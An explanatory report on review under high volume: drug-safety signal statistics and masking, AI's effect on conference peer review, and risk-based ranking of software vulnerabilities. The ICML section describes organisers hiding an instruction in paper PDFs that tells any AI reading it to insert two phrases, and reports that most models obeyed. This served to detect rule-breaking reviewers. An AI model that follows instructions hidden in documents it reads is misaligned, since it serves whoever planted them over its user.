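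Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about one medicine, and 20 of them mention liver failure. Among 1,000,000 reports about all other medicines, 2,000 mention it. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is:

PRR = (20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (2,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = 0.02 ÷ 0.002 = 10

Liver failure is therefore ten times as common in this medicine's reports as in the others. That doesn't mean the medicine makes liver failure ten times as likely. Doctors might prescribe it mainly to people with liver disease, or a news story might have prompted more people to report.

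A related measure, the information component (IC), compares the number of reports observed (O) with the number expected if the medicine and the reaction had nothing to do with each other (E):

IC = log2((O + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5))

*Cardiovascular Toxicity of Carfilzomib*, a study of a cancer drug, calculates E by multiplying the number of reports for the medicine by the number for the reaction, then dividing by the total number of reports. In the example, E is 1,000 × 2,020 ÷ 1,001,000, or about 2.02, so the IC is log2(20.5 ÷ 2.52), or about 3.0. Each point represents a doubling, so a score of 3 means roughly eight times as many reports as expected.

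Adding 0.5 to both numbers lowers the score when there are few reports. All three rows below have ten times as many reports as expected:

| Observed | Expected | IC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 20 | 3.3 |

A single report could easily be a coincidence, so a correction called shrinkage cuts its score sharply. Shrinkage has almost no effect on the score of a pattern with 200 reports. Without it, one-off reports of rare reactions would crowd the top of the list.

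### Where to set the threshold

An agency needs a rule for which combinations its software should flag. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection* (Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres, 2023) uses a common rule that requires at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square score of at least 4. The chi-square score measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. The liver-failure example scores about 160.

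EMA's rule uses the reporting odds ratio, which is close to the PRR when a reaction is rare. Candore, Monzon and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance*, list its three conditions, which a combination must meet in at least one of five world regions:

- The lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is above 1.
- There are at least five cases, or three for medicines under additional monitoring.
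- The reaction is on a list of medically important events.

In the liver-failure example, the odds ratio is 10.2 and the lower end of its interval is about 6.5. One report of liver failure among 50 reports would give the same ratio, with a lower end of about 1.4. That is still above 1, so without a minimum number of cases, a single report could trigger a flag.

Candore and colleagues compared the flags from each minimum with a list of known side effects. These results use serious reports only:

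| Minimum cases | Flags | Flags matching a known side effect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29,527 | 4,028 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 44,826 | 4,460 | 9.9% |

Lowering the minimum from five to three adds 15,299 flags, but only 432 of them match a known side effect. Reviewers would have to check about 35 extra flags for each additional match. Some unmatched flags could point to unknown side effects, although two assessors who each reviewed 40 of them found no potential signals.

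Even the lower minimum catches only 12% of the known side effects, largely because 81% of them had never been reported to EudraVigilance with the medicine in question. Of those that had been reported, the stricter rule flagged more than half.

The European Medicines Agency concludes from earlier comparisons that the choice of threshold matters more than the choice of statistic. If the threshold is too low, staff lose time to false alarms that they need for real ones, and if it is too high, the agency finds harms late or misses them.

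### When one product hides another's signal

These ratios depend on what else is in the database, so reports about one product can hide a signal for another, an effect called masking. If a new product in the liver-failure example brought in 500,000 reports, 20,000 of them mentioning liver failure, there would be 1,500,000 reports about other products, and 22,000 of those, or about 1.5%, would mention liver failure. The first medicine's PRR would fall from 10 to about 1.4, too low to raise a flag, even though its own reports hadn't changed.

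COVID-19 vaccines had this effect in 2021. Montes-Grajales and colleagues removed duplicates from three databases, including VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global collection. They found that 49.2% of VigiBase's reports that year concerned only COVID-19 vaccines. They then counted how many products in the three databases met the common rule for various reactions, with and without those reports:

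| Reaction | Flagged with vaccine reports | Flagged without them | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 221 | 387 | 43% |
| Myocarditis (inflamed heart muscle) | 190 | 280 | 32% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder) | 264 | 288 | 8% |

These reactions come from a list of 35 whose share of reports had at least tripled, so masking was probably weaker for most other reactions. Some of the hidden flags would also have been false alarms. Still, a company or agency relying on the full database could have missed real problems with older medicines.

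Masking is simple to fix once analysts know which product is causing it. Montes-Grajales and colleagues recommend leaving vaccine-only reports out of the calculation. FAERS was hardly affected, because US vaccine reports went to a separate database. AEMS now displays vaccine and drug reports on one platform, but this need not cause masking if analysts separate them when calculating the ratios.

Analysts can also calculate ratios separately for each region or age group. The European Medicines Agency says this finds more signals in large databases and raises fewer false ones. But using a narrow group can also cause masking. If most patients in the group take similar medicines, a side effect that those medicines share won't stand out.

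### Which flags experts read first

Thresholds still leave more flags than experts can investigate, so agencies also rank them, first by seriousness and novelty. Staff can usually set aside a reaction that the medicine's official information already lists, unless it seems to have become more frequent or severe.

The European Medicines Agency recommends a list of "designated medical events", which are mostly conditions usually caused by medicines, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. Assessors should see reports of these events even if the ratio is unremarkable. The agency is more cautious about giving priority to every report of a death, because that could produce many false alarms.

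Report quality matters too, because an expert can do little with a report that leaves out when the patient took the medicine. *Vigi4Eudra-score* describes a way to score how complete EudraVigilance reports are, since their growing number makes it harder to assess each one.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which analyses VigiBase for the World Health Organization, combines several kinds of evidence in a method called vigiRank. Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, explain that each combination of medicine and reaction gets a score based on five things:

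- whether people report it disproportionately often
- how many of the reports are well documented
- how many arrived in the past three years
- how many include a written account
- how many countries they come from

Reports from several countries are more convincing because a local news story or one diligent doctor is less likely to explain them. A combination with a high ratio and nothing else in its favour scores 0.023. In an invented example from Caster and colleagues, a combination with eight reports from four countries scores 0.19, about eight times as high. Three of the reports are recent, three are well documented and three include a written account.

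The centre began using vigiRank in 2014, and Caster and colleagues compared the first results with those from its earlier method, which relied on disproportionality alone. Both sets of results covered new medicines and serious reactions with no more than 30 reports.

| Result | Disproportionality alone, 2009–2013 | vigiRank, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations that staff checked | 1,592 | 194 |
| Sent for in-depth assessment | 215 | 18 |
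| Became signals | 19 | 6 |
| Checks per signal | 84 | 32 |

vigiRank therefore needed less than half as many checks to find each signal. The difference is statistically significant, but it rests on only six signals, and the people who ran the test work at the centre that developed the method. The centre also reorganised its first checks and changed some of its staff between the two periods.

Staff worked down the vigiRank list from the top, whereas under the old method they had checked each combination when it first crossed a threshold. So part of the gain may come from staff stopping before they reached the weaker candidates. The test shows that the top of the list was a good place to look, but not how many signals staff would have found further down.

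### The vaccine reports of 2021

Mass vaccination against COVID-19 strained the whole system. Manufacturers had prepared for many reports, but they received more than they had expected based on the earlier H1N1 flu pandemic, according to *Challenges and Innovations in Pharmacovigilance and Signal Management During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

The Dutch reporting centre, Lareb, normally receives about 30,000 reports a year. By May 2023 it had received more than 233,000 about COVID-19 vaccines, most of them from members of the public. *A national pharmacovigilance centre perspective on pandemic preparedness* (van Hunsel and Kant, 2025) describes how Lareb handled them. It made a web form listing common reactions, such as fever and headache, which software could turn into standard medical codes. In 2021 it processed about a third of its reports without manual work. Every day, trained assessors sorted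 the rest to find the most severe cases and those most likely to reveal something new.

People could also describe reactions in their own words. Lareb's existing coding software wasn't accurate enough for these descriptions, so staff coded them by hand, with extra checks because so many people were doing the work. During 2021 the centre received more than 17,000 reports of menstrual disorders and bleeding after menopause. Assessors had to search these manually for cases with useful details, such as test results or contraceptive use, and write to people whose reports lacked them. The work led to safety signals, but Lareb needed many more staff to do it.

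For the vaccines, agencies also knew how many people had received the product, which they usually don't, so they could compare the number of reported cases with the number that would have occurred anyway. Suppose a condition normally affects 26 in every 100,000 people a year. Among a million vaccinated people, about 30 would develop it in any six-week period even without the vaccine. If an agency receives reports of 60 cases from the six weeks after vaccination, that is twice the expected number, and the true excess may be larger because people don't report every case.

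Masking doesn't affect this comparison, because it doesn't use reports about other products, but it does require good health records. Lareb had no arrangement for using the national vaccination registry when the pandemic began, and the Netherlands had no quick way to link vaccination data with medical records.

Annual reports in VigiBase rose by about half between 2020 and 2021, but the number of potential signals that the European Medicines Agency reviewed in detail fell from 1,888 to 1,829. By 2025 it was down to 1,201. The number probably didn't rise with the reports because the extra reports concerned only a few vaccines and mostly added to combinations that staff were already watching. But masking may also have hidden some potential signals, so the lower count doesn't prove that the agency caught everything.

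### How much has AI changed?

Almost all of the growth in case reports came before generative AI was widely used. In May 2022, Ball and Dal Pan described a dramatic increase over two decades, with industry sending nearly two million reports a year to FAERS. They attributed the growth to a wider range of data sources, and a further rise to COVID-19 products.

New rules also contributed. Since November 2017, the EU has required manufacturers and national agencies to report non-serious harms in Europe to EudraVigilance. According to Candore and colleagues, such reports rose from less than 25% of European reports to about 62%.

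Drug-safety reports in Europe showed no sign of an AI-driven surge by the end of 2025. The European Medicines Agency recorded 0.5% more reports in total that year than the year before, but 11% fewer from European patients and consumers. These figures don't rule out a later increase, since AI-assisted software reports grew most sharply in 2026.

AI has had more effect on how companies and agencies process reports. Ball and Dal Pan collected F1 scores for several tools. An F1 score combines precision with recall, the share of relevant items a tool finds, and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

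| Task | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Find the sentence that describes the reaction | 0.36 |
| Decide whether a medicine caused the harm, compared with company experts | 0.71 |
| Decide whether the harm is serious | 0.76 to 0.79 |
| Decide whether a report has enough detail to assess | Above 0.80 |
| Identify the reporter's occupation | 0.91 |

Ball and Dal Pan concluded that people still had to check the tools' output. These tools are older than today's language models, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems could do.

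The FDA introduced an AI tool called InfoViP in 2022. According to Eglovitch, it builds a timeline of what happened to the patient, looks for duplicates and identifies reports with too little information to assess. Identifying these reports could save the most reading, but a cut-off that keeps every valuable report would also keep many poor ones. Ball and Dal Pan suggest that experts read a sample of the reports the software sets aside, especially those close to the cut-off.

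In 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) changed its method for detecting duplicate reports, and the number of merged reports doubled compared with 2024. EMA partly attributes the increase to the new method, but the 2025 total was only slightly higher than in 2023, so it is hard to tell how much the change helped. EMA has also piloted AI for searching medical papers and assessing cases.

AI could eventually increase the number of reports by searching places that people rarely check. Drug companies have been developing tools that scan digital media for possible side effects. A company must report any case with the four required elements, so a tool that reads millions of posts could produce many more reports even if medicines caused harm no more often. Ball and Dal Pan warn that if such tools wrongly identify harmless events as side effects, the extra reports will make real signals harder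 to detect.

More searching can yield few confirmed signals. In a trial that began in 2018, manufacturers searched EudraVigilance for signals involving selected substances. By December 2025 they had submitted 61 separate notifications, according to the European Medicines Agency. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The trial ended after the EU dropped the requirement that companies submit such notifications.

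### Why unread reports do less damage here

A case report can contribute to a signal even if no expert reads it, because the software counts it. Losing reports also does limited harm when a pattern is strong. If the database in the liver-failure example lost half its reports at random, 10 cases among 500 reports would remain for the medicine. The PRR would still be 10, and EMA's rule would flag it. If the database lost four-fifths of its reports, only four cases would remain, one short of the usual minimum.

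The 2017 rule on non-serious reports provided a real-world test of how the system handles many weak findings. Candore and colleagues found that 91.9% of flags were the same with or without those reports. The share of known side effects that the system caught rose from 10.8% to 11.2%, while precision stayed at 13.6%. When they replaced the reports with scrambled ones that paired the same medicines and reactions at random, precision fell only to 13.5%.

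The scrambled reports did create work, raising the number of flags by 4.4%. Non-serious reports were still a modest share of the database, so many more of them might do more harm. In both tests, the extra reports were spread across many medicines. A surge of reports about a single product can hide other signals, as the vaccine reports did, and a campaign of invented reports could make a safe medicine look dangerous.

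Other review bodies have less protection because their findings don't usually add up in this way. If the NVD leaves a CVE record unread, a record about a different flaw won't supply the missing details. Drug-safety agencies have the same problem when only two or three people report a reaction. Counting so few reports reveals little, so the agency depends on someone reading them closely.

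## What has AI done to peer review?

Someone has to read each manuscript, because editors can't pool manuscripts the way drug-safety agencies pool case reports. AI has helped to increase the number of manuscripts, and many reviewers now use it to write their reviews. It is much less clear whether journals and conferences make worse decisions as a result.

A journal takes submissions all year. An editor chooses reviewers for each manuscript, and the authors may revise it over several rounds. Computer scientists publish much of their important work at conferences, which review full papers. A conference receives its submissions by one deadline, gives several to each reviewer and announces its decisions on a fixed date. Volunteers called area chairs oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions. When a journal is overloaded, manuscripts can wait longer, but a conference has to decide by its fixed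 date, so its reviewers have to take on more papers, spend less time on each, or both.

Most of these unpaid reviewers also write papers. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, requires submitters to nominate a qualified author of each paper as a reviewer. But ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author who could review. It rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on its reviewing committee.

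### How much of the growth comes from AI?

Submissions to the main AI conferences have grown very quickly. The latest official counts come from AAAI and ICLR, from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and, for ICML, from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

| Conference | Submissions | Growth |
|---|---|---|
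| AAAI 2026 | Nearly 29,000 | Papers under review nearly doubled in a year |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | Up 277% since 2023 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | Up 128% since 2020 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | Up 68% since 2025 |

ICLR's 2027 meeting may have received about 60,000 submissions. That figure is unofficial and comes from Hiemstra (2026), who shared a screenshot of a post saying the total exceeded that of all previous years combined. Journals are also receiving more submissions. Those to Organization Science, a management journal, rose by 42% in the years after ChatGPT's release.

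These totals don't measure AI's effect, because research was expanding anyway. ICLR's organisers say much of the growth in machine learning came before AI tools could contribute much to research.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of AI. Their paper, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, is the source of the preprint figures that Naito cites. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online, usually before peer review. They built a detector by comparing abstracts from before ChatGPT with versions that a language model had rewritten. They counted each author as an AI user from the first abstract that the detector flagged.

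After that point, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more on the biology site bioRxiv and 60% more on the social science site SSRN. The increase ranged from 23.7% on arXiv for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% on bioRxiv for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when people write in a second language, though they say their study doesn't prove cause and effect.

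Dating AI use this way has a serious flaw. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, point out that a detector has more chances to flag a paper in a month when an author posts several. The month before an author's first flag contains no flagged papers, so the author tends to have posted fewer papers that month. Suppose an author posts two papers a month on average, with random variation, and a detector flags one paper in five at random. The month before the first flag will average only 1.6 papers. Later months average two again, so output seems to rise by 25% even though the author's underlying rate hasn't changed.

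Renault and colleagues repeated the analysis with their own version of the AI detector and found an increase of about 43%. When they instead flagged abstracts containing an ordinary word such as "data" or "paper", the increase was about 45%. AI may still have raised output, but the range of 23.7% to 89.3% does not reliably measure how much. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this research, describes another estimate, also based on signs of AI in the text, of 15% more output in 2023 and 36% more in 2024.

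Contaldi (2026) avoided detectors altogether and counted monthly arXiv submissions by field. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to the long-run rate, even though ChatGPT was available for most of that time. The extra growth in those years came from computer science, where AI research was expanding. Then, from December 2025, submissions in most other fields rose well above their earlier trends:

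| Field | Yearly growth, January 2022 to November 2025 | Distance from trend, December 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7% | 27% above |
| Quantum physics | 12% | 18% above |
| Condensed matter physics | 6% | 12% above |
| Astrophysics | 8% | 9% above |
| Quantitative biology | 14% | 12% below |
| Computer science | 24% | 6% above |

The change came shortly after companies released AI models that could work on long tasks with little supervision. It was largest in fields where people can do all their research at a desk. Mathematicians posted 3,945 papers in September 2025 and 8,203 a year later. About two-thirds of that growth came from an increase in the number of authors, and single-author papers rose most sharply. This suggests AI is helping many people finish papers alone more than it is helping a few people submit in bulk.

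Contaldi's argument relies on timing and on the differences between fields, so another change that affected the same fields in early 2026 could have produced the same pattern, though Contaldi knows of none. The counts don't measure the quality of the extra papers. The surge was large enough that arXiv began limiting submissions in October.

So most of the growth in submissions to AI conferences up to 2025 probably came from more people doing AI research. The reported jump at ICLR 2027 is harder to explain that way, because submissions would have tripled in one year, while computer science papers on arXiv grew by 33% in the first nine months of 2026. Resubmission may explain part of the difference, since a rejected paper counts again at the next conference but only once on arXiv. Newcomers may also be submitting AI-written papers that they never post as preprints. ICLR's organisers say that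 much of the recent growth at machine-learning venues comes from papers with no author qualified to review.

An editor at TMLR, a machine-learning journal, chose ten papers headed for rejection without review and invited their authors to discuss the work. Most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about it. Because these papers were already in trouble, the result is weak evidence about typical submissions.

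### AI-written reviews at ICLR

ICLR had 21,674 reviewers in 2026, up 18% from 2025, while submissions rose by 68%. Submissions per reviewer therefore rose by about 42%. Each paper still received about four reviews, as Gan found, but only because reviewers took on more papers.

Reviewers can also no longer use sophisticated writing as a quick sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published. Among AI-assisted papers, the relationship was reversed, and ICLR's review scores showed the same pattern.

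In November 2025, ICLR authors complained that some of their reviews seemed to be written by AI. One review contained 40 questions. The detection company Pangram then analysed all 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The company's own account, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), reports that it classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-written and found some AI involvement in more than half. It classed 61% of the papers as mostly human-written.

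Pangram's detector, itself an AI model, places each review in one of five categories: fully human-written, lightly AI-edited, medium AI-edited, heavily AI-edited, or fully AI-generated. To measure false alarms, Pangram ran it on reviews from ICLR 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The detector wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited and 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, but none as fully AI-generated. Even if it wrongly labelled 1 in 10,000 reviews as fully AI-generated, that would be only about eight of the 75,800.

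Detectors have more trouble, though, when a reviewer reads a paper, forms an opinion, writes rough notes and asks AI to polish them. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often mistook such reviews for AI-written ones. Pangram's check on old reviews can't measure that error, because people wrote those reviews without AI. The 21% is therefore good evidence that AI produced much of the text, but weaker evidence that reviewers had stopped making their own judgements.

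Emi argues that many reviewers had used AI for more than polishing, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and polishing alone shouldn't change a score. That is plausible, but reviewers who use AI may be more lenient or less experienced to begin with.

ICLR had banned undisclosed AI use but didn't punish reviewers based on detector results. ICLR (2026) ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had classed as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs treated the result as one sign of possible low quality. ICLR said it would drop reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for poor reviews, whether or not those reviewers had used AI.

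### How overload feeds AI reviewing

AI helps authors submit more papers. Many of those authors also have to review, so they have more to read and less time for each paper, and some ask AI to write the review. According to Emi, AI reviews tend to be long and contain little information. Authors then spend time answering generic questions, many of which they could have got from an AI tool before submitting, and area chairs have more text to read.

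The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi quotes, argues that the only way to tell whether an AI-generated review is sound is to put in as much effort as reviewing the paper would take. An area chair must then either do the reviewer's job or risk passing on an AI system's opinion as an expert's.

Some direct evidence suggests that workload drives reviewers to use AI. Kim and colleagues surveyed people who had reviewed for ICML 2026 or overseen its reviews, and those who had broken the rules on AI often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. Reviewers who used AI also said it saved them time. People may give workload as an excuse, so a better test would follow the same reviewers over several years and check whether they used AI more when they had more papers to review.

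### ICML's ban on AI use

ICML let authors require that their reviewers use no AI. Other papers could go to reviewers who were allowed to use AI to understand the paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. ICML did not place reviewers under the ban if they strongly preferred to use AI, so every reviewer under it had agreed to it.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers caught people who broke that agreement. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any AI system that read it to include both phrases in the review. There are about 14 billion possible pairs, so a person would almost never use the right two by chance. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review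 under the ban at 0.0001, and they checked every flagged review by hand.

They found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 people. They deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their work. They also rejected 497 papers because the author who had agreed to review in exchange for the submission had broken the ban. This also penalized co-authors who may not have known about the violation.

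The trap was easy to avoid, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. It caught reviewers who gave the PDF to an AI system and copied out the answer, but not those who rewrote the answer or removed the instruction from the PDF. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

Many more reviewers probably broke the ban than were caught. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. Authors required the ban for 29% of papers in the main track, so if reviewers were spread evenly, at least 5,000 worked under it. If 22.5% of them used AI, more than 1,100 people broke the ban, over twice the number caught. The survey had only 1,486 respondents, who may not be typical, though people tend to under-report breaking rules.

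ICML also randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one policy or the other. AI use differed greatly between the two groups, with 91.5% of surveyed reviewers under the looser policy saying they had used it. Yet the acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores and reviewers' confidence were nearly the same. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better.

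This is good evidence that allowing limited AI use doesn't make reviewers more generous or harsher on average, but it doesn't show that they made the right decisions. If reviewers under one policy had accepted more bad papers and rejected equally many more good ones, the acceptance rate would have stayed the same. The experiment also compared policies rather than actual AI use, and many reviewers broke the policy they were given. Under the looser policy, 36.5% said they had used AI in a prohibited way.

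### References to papers that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent references. These errors are useful for studying peer review because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists, while judging a scientific claim usually takes an expert.

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked the references in the final versions of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer-security conference USENIX Security. Their software looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for any it can't find. They counted a reference only if the cited work doesn't exist or the list of authors is substantially wrong, so mistakes such as a wrong year didn't count.

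Usually less than 1% of references failed this test, but in 2025 about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two that probably did. A low rate per reference can affect many papers because each paper has many references. If every paper had 50 references and 0.7% of all references were invented and randomly distributed across papers, about 5% of papers would contain at least two invented references.

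Other checks find lower rates. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses results from the detection company GPTZero, which scanned 4,841 NeurIPS 2025 papers. It found 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. GPTZero's staff confirmed each case by hand, while Russinovich and colleagues counted "likely" cases and included wrong author lists. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but the gap is large enough that the true rate at NeurIPS is uncertain.

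The increase over time is better established. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent meeting. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references across four large collections of papers and also found a sharp rise. The share of biomedical papers citing a nonexistent work rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*.

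Reviewers let these errors through, but they may be as careful as before. They may never have checked references, which mattered less when authors rarely invented them. In Naito's formula for undetected errors, the rise could come entirely from more papers (V) and more errors per paper (p), with the chance of detection (d) unchanged. An invented reference shows that the authors didn't check their own text, but it doesn't prove that the paper's results are wrong.

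Software can do much of this work cheaply. Russinovich and colleagues spent about four cents a paper in one scan. At that rate, scanning all of ICLR's 2026 submissions would cost less than $800. Confirming the results takes more work. ICLR's own tool raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined each flagged paper. ICLR then rejected every paper with a confirmed invention and let authors appeal.

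### Have decisions become worse?

Peer review was unreliable long before AI. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 26% of them. Since most papers are rejected, this meant each committee turned down more than half of the papers the other accepted. If the committees had decided at random, they would have turned down about three-quarters.

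NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since the first experiment, but decisions had not become noticeably less consistent.

Human reviewers were not good at finding errors either. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had planted in a paper. Blaming AI for a bad decision today therefore requires evidence that reviewers would have done better without it.

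Unreliable decisions also give authors a reason to submit more. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, an author who submits five has a 41% chance of getting at least one accepted, assuming the decisions are independent. AI may have cut the time needed to write the other four from months to days, so the same level of unreliability now attracts more submissions.

Both NeurIPS experiments took place before ChatGPT, so they can't show how AI has affected decisions since. ICLR's 2026 results are also a poor guide. Partway through review, someone leaked the names of authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and attempts to rig scores followed. ICLR reset the scores and gave every paper a new area chair. It says acceptance tracked reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years, but that doesn't show whether the opinions were sound.

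Repeating the two-committee experiment would help. With about 880 papers, a change of more than roughly four percentage points from the 2021 disagreement rate would be unlikely to arise by chance. A rise would suggest that decisions had become less reliable, but a fall would be harder to interpret, because reviewers on both committees might be relying on the same AI model and making the same mistakes. To distinguish shared mistakes from better reviewing, organisers would also need to include papers with known flaws or wait to see which accepted results held up.

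## How does ranking by risk work, and when does it fail?

A review body that can't read everything can still choose what to read. Risk-based prioritisation puts findings in order of the harm expected if nobody reviews them. The aim is to spend each hour of review where it prevents the most harm, which gives this rule:

priority = (chance the finding is real × harm if ignored × chance that review helps) ÷ reviewer time

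Suppose a security team receives three kinds of report, and measures harm in thousands of dollars:

| Report | Chance real | Harm if ignored | Chance review helps | Hours | Harm prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flaw that the vendor is already fixing | 90% | 100 | 10% | 1 | 9.0 |
| Severe flaw that is hard to reproduce | 50% | 100 | 80% | 8 | 5.0 |
| Moderate flaw that is easy to check | 30% | 40 | 90% | 1 | 10.8 |

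The moderate flaw ranks first, although it is the least harmful and the least likely to be real. In eight hours, a reviewer could prevent about $86,000 of expected harm by checking eight reports like it, or $40,000 by checking one severe flaw that is hard to reproduce.

*Really responsive risk-based regulation*, by the legal scholars Black and Baldwin (2010), gives an example in which inspecting the riskiest company first removes less risk. Scatterco poses 90 units of risk and Millco poses 80. Spending £5,000 on Scatterco, which is disorganised and spread over many sites, removes 20 units, while spending the same amount on Millco removes 60. A regulator that always starts with the biggest risk would choose Scatterco and remove a third as much risk as it could have at Millco.

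A regulator that gave uncooperative firms low priority would reward them for resisting. Black and Baldwin therefore recommend scoring a firm's risk separately from how easily the regulator can reduce it, so that officials have to decide openly how to balance the two.

### What ranking can and can't do about volume

Suppose a body receives 1,000 findings, 50 of them serious, and has time to review 200. If it chooses at random, it will catch about 10 of the serious ones. If it uses a ranking that puts 40 of the 50 in the top 200, it will catch 40. Now let volume grow tenfold while the staff stays the same:

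| Findings | Serious | How the body picks 200 | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | At random | 10 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 50 | Good ranking | 40 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 500 | At random | 10 | 490 |
| 10,000 | 500 | The same good ranking | 40 | 460 |
| 10,000 | 500 | Perfect ranking | 200 | 300 |

The fourth row assumes that the ranking still puts 80% of the serious findings in the top fifth, spread evenly within it. The top 2,000 then contain 400 serious findings, and the 200 that staff have time to read contain 40. A ranking that is more accurate near the very top would let staff catch more, but even a perfect one would leave 300 serious findings unread.

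### How many flaws do attackers use, and how soon?

Software security is a good field for testing rankings, because attacks eventually reveal many of the flaws that mattered. VulnCheck keeps a catalog of exploited flaws, including many that are missing from CISA's KEV catalog. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to about 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period. The ratio had peaked at 2.7% in late 2023. Flaws that AI had helped to find were no more likely to be exploited than others, since attackers had used 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%.

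The 1.4% is a rough guide, because many of the 495 flaws were first published in earlier years and attackers may still use more of the new ones. Zero Day Clock does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now file CVEs.

Exploitation has grown too, though probably more slowly than publication. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that published CVEs had risen 105% in a year by October, while additions to the KEV catalog had risen 37%. Microsoft's September release covered 975 vulnerabilities, and attackers had already used three of them.

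The gap may be closing. KIberblick reports that VulnCheck had counted 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November. If VulnCheck counted these the same way as the 495, it added nearly 870 in four and a half months, almost as many as the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) reported for all of 2025. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues, had counted only 674 by the end of August, so part of the jump may come from differences in counting.

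Attackers are also moving faster. According to Garrity, the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. In about 23% of cases, exploitation began on or before the day of publication, down from 29%. No ranking of published flaws could have prevented the first attacks in those cases. But for half of the exploited flaws, defenders had at least 80 days before exploitation began, which is long enough for a good ranking to help.

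### Four ways to rank software flaws

Security teams mostly use four tools, which answer different questions:

| Tool | Question | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | How severe is the flaw? | A score from 0 to 10 | Whether anyone is likely to attack |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | How likely is exploitation in the next 30 days? | A probability, updated daily | How much damage an attack would do |
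| KEV catalog | Have attackers already used it? | Listed or not listed | Attacks that nobody has confirmed |
| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | What should this organisation do? | A category, such as "track" or "act" | The order within each category |

Of the priority rule's inputs, CVSS mainly estimates harm, EPSS estimates the chance that harm will occur, and SSVC combines some of both. None estimates how long a flaw will take to deal with.

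*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth scoring system to 600 Microsoft flaws and found very little agreement, even about which flaws belonged at the top. The disagreement isn't surprising, because one score measures severity and another measures likelihood, but it means that a team's choice of scoring system largely determines which flaws the team reviews.

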